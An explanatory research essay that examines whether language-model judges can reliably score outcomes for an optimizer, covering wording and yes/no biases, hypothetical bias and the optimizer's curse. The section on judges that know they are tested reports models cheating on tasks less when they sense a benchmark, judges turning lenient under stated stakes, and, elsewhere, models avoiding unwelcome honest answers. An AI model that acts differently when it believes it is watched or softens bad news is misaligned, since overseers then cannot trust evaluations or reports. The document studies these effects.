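A model that answers "no" to two wordings of the same moral question can contradict itself. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If the model answers "no" to both "Should they leave the call to help?" and "Should they stay on the call rather than help?", its first answer advises them to stay on the call and its second advises them to leave.

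The example illustrates a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first study gave 285 Americans and the models 22 dilemmas. In 13 of these, following a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good. The models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more often than people. This omission bias appeared whether or not acting would break the rule. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good, and the models were more altruistic than people.

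In their second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording, while people showed no such tendency. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts.

Omission bias is a problem for Barnett's proposal because a judge with this bias can score the same outcome differently depending on whether someone caused it or allowed it. Some moral theories give weight to that difference, but none makes the right choice depend on whether the question is worded so that "yes" or "no" expresses it.

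The fourth study tested three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases. The version without chatbot training had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. This is good evidence for Llama, but it covers only one family of models. Marks and Vollberg's flat ratings of money, by contrast, already appeared in a Llama model without chatbot training. Different distortions therefore seem to enter at different stages of training, so fixing one stage won't remove them all.

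### What causes the reversals

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several possible causes in ten newer models, using about 1.35 million answers to moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has a course of action that does more good but breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses that course when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

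stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

A consistent supporter has *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 1, which gives a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1. Its stance is 0 and its bias is −1, so its answers don't indicate a position on the dilemma.

"Yes" usually comes before "no" in a question, so Huang also swapped their order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" did. On average, support for a course of action was 70 percentage points lower when supporting it meant answering "yes" rather than "no", and 21 points lower when the supporting answer came first rather than last.

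Some newer models pass this test but have a different bias. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label expressed which verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no questions. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, whether the question was if it approved or if it opposed. This resembles human yes-saying. In the ordinary questions, a bias towards the word "no" had presumably cancelled it out.

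The bias is strongest where a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the probability of endorsing a course as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where θ is the model's underlying support for the course, on a scale from −1 to 1. The size of *m* measures how far the wording shifts that support, and *s* how gradually the answer changes as support rises. Suppose the wording shifts support by 0.4 and *s* is 0.1. A course with support of 0.8 wins at least 98% of the time under either wording. A course with support of 0.1 wins 5% of the time under one wording and 99% under the other. The wording can therefore decide between the close candidates that an optimizer compares late in its search.

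Numerical ratings were much more stable. Huang had the models rate each course under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and the stances typically varied by about 0.14 on a range from −1 to 1. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it, and the results closely tracked the ratings. Ratings seem safer than yes-or-no verdicts, but in Marks and Vollberg's study, models' separate ratings barely responded to amounts of money.

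Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers enough to undermine earlier conclusions about their morals.

The order of the options also appears to affect models much more than people. In Ohio's 1992 elections, where the order of names varied between precincts, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that being listed first gained a candidate about 2.5 percentage points on average. In Huang's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning favoured the last answer by 33 points. Reusens and colleagues had to drop several small models from their hotel study, partly because the models kept picking the first room whatever its features. The gap is large, though elections and hotel rooms are very different choices. Order bias is also the easiest of these biases to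 cancel, by asking each question in both orders.

### Stating who dies

Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result, the low value that GPT-4o seemed to place on American lives, depends heavily on wording. One pair of options, for example, was a world in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and one in which 500 Muslims are. The prompt didn't say what happened to the other group. A reader re-ran the published code with a prompt that also stated who died under each option, and GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

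| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but a planner that trades one group's lives against another's needs the sizes of the gaps.

The reader suspected that models saw the original options as two pieces of news rather than as a choice that would harm someone. In one test, GPT-4o mini preferred receiving $30 to saving a person from terminal illness with 68% probability, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. When the $30 option also stated that the person dies, the model almost always chose to save the person. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, could not reproduce the preference for $30, and the reader then found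 that the model's probabilities varied between sessions.

Mazeika's main reply was that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their values need not match. The original prompt was meant to present each option as news, to be judged against what the model would otherwise expect. Mazeika added that letting the model reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

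That is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, since a framing effect requires the outcome to stay the same. But it weakens the alarming interpretation of the original numbers. The reader gave the example of doctors saving a malaria patient. In Nigeria this is simply good news, but in the United States it also means that someone caught malaria, which is a bad surprise. A model could prefer the Nigerian news and still value the two lives equally. Mazeika answered that terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere. This is true, but it doesn't explain why stating the deaths shrank the gaps so much.

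Barnett's proposal has a problem whether the scores change with the wording or the model is guessing the parts of the outcome that a short description leaves out. A developer could avoid the guessing by describing every consequence, but that is impossible for a plan that affects the whole world.

### Irrelevant details and relevant ones

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short passages and images and placed them before unrelated moral questions. These showed or described things that should not affect the answer, such as a pleasant picnic or a pile of garbage. The idea comes from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, although critics dispute some of that research.

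Unpleasant passages reduced Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following a moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral passages also reduced it. In these clear cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points on average compared with neutral ones in any model, so much of Llama's drop seems to come from adding any text at all. Three of the four models were very small, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change in its judgments of other people's behaviour. Direct instructions about emotion can have stronger effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when its prompt told it to feel fear, even when the gamble paid much better on average.

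Other details might reasonably affect a judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with relatives. Across 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

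In a survey of 132 participants, people shifted by similar amounts but in response to different details. They responded most when the victims were relatives (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11 points) and explicit benefits (8 points). Most models responded most to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50. A developer who compared a judge with people only on plain descriptions could therefore miss how it responds to vivid ones, and an optimizer that writes its own descriptions could get a higher score by making them vivid.

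### Whether better models are more consistent

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether such biases fade as models improve. They tested older, smaller and larger models from four companies on classic psychology questions, some about beliefs and others about preferences.

Belief questions have correct answers, and better models got more of them right. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, the smaller but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On preference questions, however, better models were more likely to share human inconsistencies. In one question, the respondent first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000. In a second question, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000. The sure option leaves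 them with $1,500 in both cases, and the coin toss with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the sure gain in the first case and gamble in the second. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences along with their inconsistencies. But the study used only six questions, and its models date from 2023 and 2024. The trend doesn't seem to have continued for gambles. The newer models in Marks and Vollberg's study mostly followed the average payoff and showed little loss aversion, and *Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent with the standard theory. The biases in answering moral questions show no such improvement. Every model Huang tested had at least one, and neither newer nor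 larger models were reliably better.

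## Judgments that carry no consequences

Someone who tells an interviewer that they would pay $50 to protect a wetland doesn't have to hand over $50. When economists ask for the money, people usually pay less than they said they would, a gap called hypothetical bias. A judge model's verdicts are hypothetical in a stronger sense, because the model faces no consequences, whatever it answers.

### Promised and actual payments

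To measure the bias, researchers offer the same choice in two versions, either to the same people or to separate groups. Nobody pays or receives anything in the hypothetical version, while in the real version people pay the sum they named and receive the good. Researchers then divide the average promised payment by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means there is no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the average promise was twice the average payment.

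Researchers can only run a version with real payment for goods they can deliver. For public goods, the payment is nearly always a donation, usually from money the researchers have just given participants. The bias in hypothetical answers is therefore hardest to measure for goods such as an unspoiled coast, where surveys are most needed.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites meta-analyses in which the ratio of hypothetical to real values ranges from 1.2 to 3.13. John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. Joseph Little and Robert Berrens extended that work in 2004 and found the highest ratio, 3.13. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of only 1.35 in 28 studies. In 2019, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found the lowest, an overstatement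 of about 21%.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the bias is summarized by a mean or a median. Most of the ratios in Murphy's data were modest but a few were very large, so the mean was 2.6, nearly twice the median. Four studies with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 9 would have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 3.2, and a researcher could report either in an abstract as the typical bias. The analyses also covered different goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods, which people are used to buying, whereas the earlier analyses included public goods. List and Gallet found that the type of good affected the size of the bias.

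The effect of the question format is less settled. Murphy and colleagues, and later Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu in a 2018 meta-analysis, found signs that people exaggerate less when they choose between options than when they name a value directly. A 2012 meta-analysis found no support for this, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people exaggerate more when they choose between options.

Two experiments that Haghani and colleagues describe suggest why people overstate the value of some goods more than others. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared hypothetical and real choices about donating to a wildlife campaign and about a voucher, and found that people exaggerated the value of the campaign but not of the voucher. Laura Taylor and colleagues found a similar contrast between planting trees in public spaces and a private good. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter's explanation is that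 people enjoy seeing themselves as good people, and a survey lets them do so without spending money. They added that the warm glow of giving may inflate real donations too.

Almost every question put to Barnett's judge would concern morally loaded outcomes, where people exaggerate most. A model presumably gets no warm glow, but developers train chatbots partly on the approval of human raters, who may like answers that sound generous. That might be one reason the newest models' valuations of clean rivers in Alexander and Kling's study were four to six times those of households in the original survey, though nobody has tested this.

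Haghani and colleagues focus on choice experiments, in which people choose between options with several features and the researcher infers how much they value each feature, as in the hotel-room study. They found 57 papers that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. The bias was often negligible in health research and common in transport and consumer research, while environmental studies had conflicting results.

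Many of these studies found that people exaggerated how much they would pay in total, or how often they would buy anything at all, but got the exchange rates between features about right once the researchers had allowed for differences in noise. A person might overstate their interest in an electric car and still report accurately how much range they would give up for a lower price. If hypothetical answers multiply every value by the same factor *k*, the factor cancels:

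*ka* / *kb* = *a* / *b*

If all values were inflated to the same degree, the inflation would not affect an optimizer that only compares judged outcomes with one another. But an optimizer that weighed inflated values against real money or labour would approve too many projects. It would also misrank outcomes if some kinds of good were inflated more than others, as the wildlife and voucher results suggest.

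Economists can't predict the size of hypothetical bias from first principles. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues quote John Loomis, who wrote in 2011 that no general theory of the bias is widely accepted. They also found that only 2.7% of publications on choice experiments mention hypothetical bias or the wider question of whether results hold outside the survey.

### When a truthful answer pays

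Richard Carson and Theodore Groves proposed a partial theory in 2007. They asked when a self-interested respondent would have a reason to tell the truth. Take a referendum on a policy that is worth *v* to a voter and would cost them a tax of *t*, and suppose that one more yes vote raises the chance of the policy going ahead by *q*. Then

expected gain from voting yes = *q* × (*v* − *t*)

If *q*, the chance that the vote affects the outcome, is even slightly above zero, respondents do best by voting truthfully, which means yes if the policy is worth more to them than the tax and no if it is worth less. If *q* is zero, every answer has the same result, so the theory doesn't predict how they will answer. They may be honest, careless or eager to please. Economists therefore care about consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answer may affect what happens.

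Even people who believe their answer counts may not answer truthfully, because some questions reward a strategic answer. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would donate to a new nature reserve. Saying yes might help to get the reserve started, and nobody has to pay later, so anyone who might want the reserve should say yes. A company that asks whether people would buy a new product has the same problem. With three or more options, a voter may abandon their favourite for one with a better chance of winning. The format that avoids these problems is a single yes-or-no vote on a compulsory payment, which is roughly what the *Exxon Valdez* survey used.

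The theory also casts doubt on some of the evidence for hypothetical bias. When researchers collect real donations for a public good, people have a reason to give less than the good is worth to them and let others pay. The promised payment is too high and the real one too low, so if people promise three times what they give, that doesn't mean they value the good at a third of what they promised.

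Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested consequentiality in a 2012 field experiment. Some participants made choices that bound them to pay, while others' choices had no direct financial consequences. They concluded that people can reveal their true preferences for public goods without paying, provided they think their choices have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. In theory, any chance should be enough, so the results fit the theory well but not perfectly. Experimenters also can't fully control what participants believe, and people who trust the government to listen may differ from others in what they value.

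The formula has no obvious *t* for a judge model, which pays no tax, and it is unclear whether the model has a *v*, so the theory gives no reason to expect either true or false answers. But *q* is far from zero, because a judge whose verdicts serve as the reward largely decides what the optimizer does, while one survey respondent among a thousand barely affects a policy.

A judge that cared about outcomes would have reason to answer strategically, because it would be scoring many options on a scale instead of casting one vote. Suppose a developer averages the scores of two judges. A judge that slightly prefers plan A, and expects the other to prefer plan B, would do best to give A ten out of ten and B zero. Its scores would then misstate its values. Barnett's proposal is safest from this problem if the judge has no stake in the outcome, but economists worry about people's answers under that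 same condition.

### What models endorse and what they choose

Researchers have looked for something like hypothetical bias in models by comparing the values a model endorses in general with the choices it makes in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and paired them with specific scenarios. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then put the model in charge of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else. How often a model endorsed a principle in general differed from how often it followed that principle in the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

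Some of these differences aren't contradictions. Asked a general question, GPT-4.1 said yes to sacrificing one life to save five. In the matching scenario, it swerved when one person was in the way but not when two were. Someone can consistently accept one death, but not two, to save five people. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching scenario had the model play a character choosing a date. The model's answer about how most people behave doesn't commit it to choosing the same way.

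Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They point out that the car was hypothetical, like the general question, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference. A mismatch between them looks more like a framing effect than hypothetical bias, since neither had real consequences.

Gu and colleagues had to drop a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking of the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

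When the models had to pick a side every time, how well their abstract value rankings matched their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those answers from the ranking. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, and it rose for other models too. Forcing an answer had apparently filled the abstract rankings with preferences the models barely had. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models chose the neutral option so often that few decisive choices remained to build a ranking from, so their low correlation is weak evidence of whether their values and choices agree.

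The size of the gap thus depends heavily on whether a model may decline to choose. Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48% of the abstract comparisons when allowed to. Human respondents also have difficulty choosing. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges by several priorities, each of which carries authority. When these conflict, a forced choice can distort the result. Their analysis suggests that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce how many questions are needed to learn what they want.

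An optimizer needs a score for every outcome, so it has trouble using such answers. The two neutral answers mean different things, though a developer might record both as a tie. A small improvement to one of two exactly equal outcomes should make it the better one, but it may not decide the comparison if the answer depends on something the description left out. A judge that often answers "depends" also fails von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that the chooser can compare any two options, so no single scale represents its judgments. Forcing it to choose produces a scale, but treats arbitrary answers as preferences.

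Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made others, including all the Claude models, less consistent.

### Choices that models have to carry out

Wang and colleagues tried to give models' choices some consequence by making 20 models do the task they picked. In one experiment, models chose between working through a list of items and working through a list twice as long. Some tasks were dull, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter list when the task was dull, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it.

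Questions that asked for an ethical judgment were among those that all 20 models chose least often. The models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that, given such a question and an otherwise similar one, the models would choose the other about six times in seven. These preferences don't necessarily affect a judge model's verdicts, because it can't turn down the questions it receives. But Barnett's proposal would use a judge model almost entirely for ethical judgments, and a model that avoids giving bad news when it can might soften the news when it has to answer.

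This is the closest that any of these studies comes to economists' experiments with real payments, but it has two weaknesses. First, a person who picks the longer list gives up time they could have spent on something else, but it is hard to say what a model loses by writing out 160 Roman numerals. Wang and colleagues used a model's output as a measure of its effort and acknowledged that this was only a proxy. Second, the choices concern what the model does next, whereas a value function has to score states of the world, and researchers cannot bring about an outcome such as the end of malaria to test a model's stated preference for it.

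Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, took another route, using decisions with uncertain results. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified medical cases and asked separately for the probability that the patient was ill and for a decision: ill, not ill or defer. The two answers together imply how the model weighs its possible mistakes. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises expected harm should diagnose illness when

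*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

where *p* is the probability of illness, *c*_FP the cost of a false alarm and *c*_FN the cost of a missed illness. If a model switches to "ill" at 20%, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated these costs with a random utility model, then asked each model what costs it would use.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some weighting of outcomes, but all the models struggled to describe that weighting accurately. They also had trouble adopting a weighting that the researchers specified. A developer who asks a model how bad a missed illness is will therefore get a different weight than if they infer it from the model's diagnoses.

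Economists usually trust people's choices over their stated preferences, because people have to live with what they choose. That reason doesn't apply to the model's diagnoses, since the cases were hypothetical and the model would face no consequences even if a real patient did. The ratio the model stated might be closer to what doctors and patients want than the ratio implied by its diagnoses.

### Judges that know they are being tested

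A survey respondent's answer can depend on whether they think it will affect a decision. The nearest equivalent for a model may be whether it treats a prompt as a test. If a model gives careful verdicts in tests and different ones in deployment, the developer's checks won't show how it judges in deployment.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening.

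A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and there is less evidence on whether it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

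Two other results suggest that a model's idea of what a test is for matters more than the fact of being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and false descriptions of its purpose moved performance in opposite directions.

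The other result comes from a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hints at what the test is about, but the experiment covers only one environment.

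Wang and colleagues argue that awareness of testing threatens their results less than most, because a model can't easily guess the "right" answer to a choice between fewer and more Roman numerals. That argument doesn't apply to questions about whether an outcome is good, because the answer the tester hopes to hear is often obvious.

These studies concern agents at work, but *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly by telling them what their verdicts would be used for. Three open models judged the safety of the same 1,520 chatbot responses under four versions of the instructions. One version mentioned no consequences. The others added that low scores would lead to the chatbot's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would bring it to millions of users.

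The judges became slightly more lenient when told that their scores had consequences. The largest shift reported for the main safety benchmark was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. The model called 33.1% of them unsafe when it was told nothing about consequences and 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide release. This is odd, because wide release is a reason to be stricter.

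Typical shifts were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report averages of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points over two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results, averaged over both, come to between 0.3 and 2.6. Most of the effect is in one benchmark, where 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency. In the other, 16 moved towards leniency, 13 towards strictness and 7 stayed the same. Some of the responses that the judges stopped calling unsafe were in fact harmless, so leniency was not always a mistake.

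It is also uncertain whether the stakes caused the shift. All three additions pushed the judges in the same direction, whether the consequence was a punishment or a reward, and none was compared with an added passage of the same length that mentioned no stakes. Shaw and colleagues' distractor experiment showed that merely adding text can change a small model's moral judgments.

Gupta and colleagues put more weight on their finding that the one judge that reasoned in writing never acknowledged the stakes in 4,560 judgments. They searched its reasoning for keywords that included "consequence" and "production". These ordinary words would probably appear occasionally in thousands of passages about dangerous requests, so a count of zero makes the search look suspect.

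Taken at face value, a shift of two or three points is small compared with the 70 points by which swapping "yes" and "no" moved verdicts in Huang's study. However, all three judges were much weaker than the models a developer would use now, and peralice's comparison suggests that a new version of a model may be sensitive to a task's purpose even if the previous version was not. A developer can easily repeat Gupta and colleagues' test on any new judge, with a neutral passage as a control. Testing the condition in which the verdicts count is harder. An economist makes a choice real by collecting the money. A developer can tell a judge that its verdicts will train another system, and can make that true, but a model that suspects a test in nearly every run may not believe it.

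## What maximising does to a distorted judgment

A planner that uses a judge model picks the outcome with the highest score. Depending on the kind of error in the scores, a distortion can then matter far more than it does in a single answer, or not matter at all.

### Two meanings of amplification

The judge's score for an outcome *x* has three parts:

*J*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *B*(*x*) + *e*

*V*(*x*) is the true value, or what the developer wants the score to measure. *B*(*x*) is systematic bias, which recurs whenever someone asks the same question, and *e* is noise, which changes from one answer to the next. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same breakdown for judge models that score text against a rubric.

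Maximising can amplify the error in two senses. First, the judgment overrates the chosen outcome relative to the average one. Second, the search loses true value, and the loss grows as the search gets stronger. One can measure this loss as the difference in *V* between the best outcome the search considered and the one it picked. The loss can grow even while the chosen outcomes improve, because a wider search also finds better outcomes that it doesn't pick. In a worse case, the chosen outcomes themselves deteriorate as the search continues, which AI researchers call overoptimization.

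The first kind of amplification can occur without the second. If a judge doubles every value, the bias equals the true value, so the chosen outcome has the largest bias. But nothing is lost, because it is also the best outcome.

### Distortions that leave the choice unchanged

The same is true whenever *J* = *g*(*V*) for some strictly increasing function *g*, because *J* then ranks outcomes in the same order as *V*. A judge that scores bird rescues by the logarithm of the number saved will still choose the largest rescue, as long as the outcomes are certain and every option is a bird rescue.

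This requires that *g* never level off. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one question, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is effectively random and its expected quality is about 0.74.

When the curve is nearly flat, noise can also easily change which option scores higher. If a judge's scores for two rescues differ by only $8, and each score carries random error with a standard deviation of $8, the judge will pick the smaller rescue about a quarter of the time.

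Training a model on scores is more sensitive to those scores than choosing between answers is, because training also responds to the gaps between them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two scoring methods that rank every answer identically can still produce different models.

### Scope neglect

In the bird survey, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A planner that scored schemes separately by these averages and summed the scores would value one scheme that saves 200,000 birds at $88, and a hundred schemes that save 2,000 each at $8,000. It would spend up to $7,912 on extra administration to run the hundred schemes instead of the one, without saving any more birds.

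More generally, if value rises with quantity at a constant elasticity *ε*, splitting a project into *n* equal parts multiplies its total score by

*n*^(1 − *ε*)

For the bird survey, *ε* is about 0.02, so splitting a project into 100 parts multiplies the score by 91. Even at 0.58, roughly the figure from Chung's rainforest study, the same split would multiply the score by 7. This false gain grows without limit as a planner divides its projects more finely.

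Barnett's judge would score whole outcomes, which removes the incentive to split one scheme into many, because a world with 200,000 more birds gets the same score however many schemes produced it. But the flat valuation still distorts trade-offs. Going from 2,000 birds to 200,000 adds only $8 to the score, so if values add, anything else the judge values at more than $8 outweighs the other 198,000 birds. A planner with few alternatives might save all the birds anyway because it has no better use for the money. A stronger planner searches more options and will nearly always find one that adds more than $8, which makes losing the birds more likely.

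Logarithmic scoring favours small, certain gains over larger, uncertain ones, as it did in the choice between saving 100 people and a coin toss. If the judge scores a rescue by the base-10 logarithm of the number of birds saved, and gives 0 if none are, saving 2,000 birds for certain (3.30) beats a 60% chance of saving 200,000 (0.6 × 5.30, or 3.18). The planner would prefer the gamble only if the chance of success were above about 62%. This threshold rises with the stakes, reaching about 76% if both numbers of birds are a thousand times larger.

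### Wording and hypothetical inflation

An optimizer that writes its own descriptions can raise its score without changing the outcome. Suppose each description adds an independent error to the score, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. On average, error alone puts the highest-scoring of 10 descriptions 1.54*s* above a typical one. The gap is 2.51*s* for 100 descriptions and 3.24*s* for 1,000. A plan that is worse by 3*s* can therefore outscore a better one if the optimizer tries 1,000 descriptions of the worse plan and only one of the better plan.

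If the optimizer tries a thousand descriptions of every plan, these bonuses mostly cancel. The comparison is then more accurate than with one description per plan, because the best of a thousand errors varies from plan to plan by only about 0.35*s*. But the bonuses cancel only if wording matters equally for every plan. Where it matters twice as much, the bonus is 6.48*s*. Huang found that wording shifts a model's judgments most when the model is nearly undecided. If judges are less sure about unfamiliar outcomes, a search over descriptions will favour unfamiliar plans. Real wording effects also follow patterns, so an optimizer that has learned that vivid descriptions score well can write them without searching.

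Hypothetical inflation can reverse a ranking only if it multiplies the values of different goods by different factors. Suppose, for illustration, that people inflate one good by 3.13 and another by 1.2, the highest and lowest averages in the meta-analyses, and that the goods are truly worth 40 and 60. Their scores are then 125 and 72, and the optimizer picks the worse one. With these factors, it picks the first good unless the second is worth more than 2.6 times as much. An optimizer that searches across many kinds of goods will tend to pick the kind whose value people exaggerate most.

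### The optimizer's curse

Errors can mislead a planner even if they favour no particular kind of outcome. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), an article on business decisions.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each truly worth zero, whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because every option is worth zero. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave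 0.22 for this last figure because of a mistake in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed it after a consultant noticed.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let *c* be the chosen option and *b* the one that is truly best. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as *b* and at most as high a true value, so

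*J*(*c*) − *V*(*c*) ≥ *J*(*b*) − *V*(*b*)

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for *b* is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, must average zero or more. Errors that all the options share make the disappointment smaller. If a judge overrates every plan by the same amount, its choice between plans doesn't change.

With one more assumption, it is possible to work out how much of an apparent gain is real. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *t*², and the errors follow another, unrelated to value, with mean zero and variance *s*². The scores then have variance *t*² + *s*². The best prediction of value from score is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of the two (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the scores. The errors are unrelated to value, so the covariance is just *t*², and

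average *V* given *J* = *m* + (*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)) × (*J* − *m*)

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. It is a half if errors vary as much as true values do, and zero if the options all describe the same outcome. Averaging repeated answers reduces the part of *s*² that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from any bias that varies between outcomes.

This table assumes that *t* and *s* are both 1, and measures everything from the average option.

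| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
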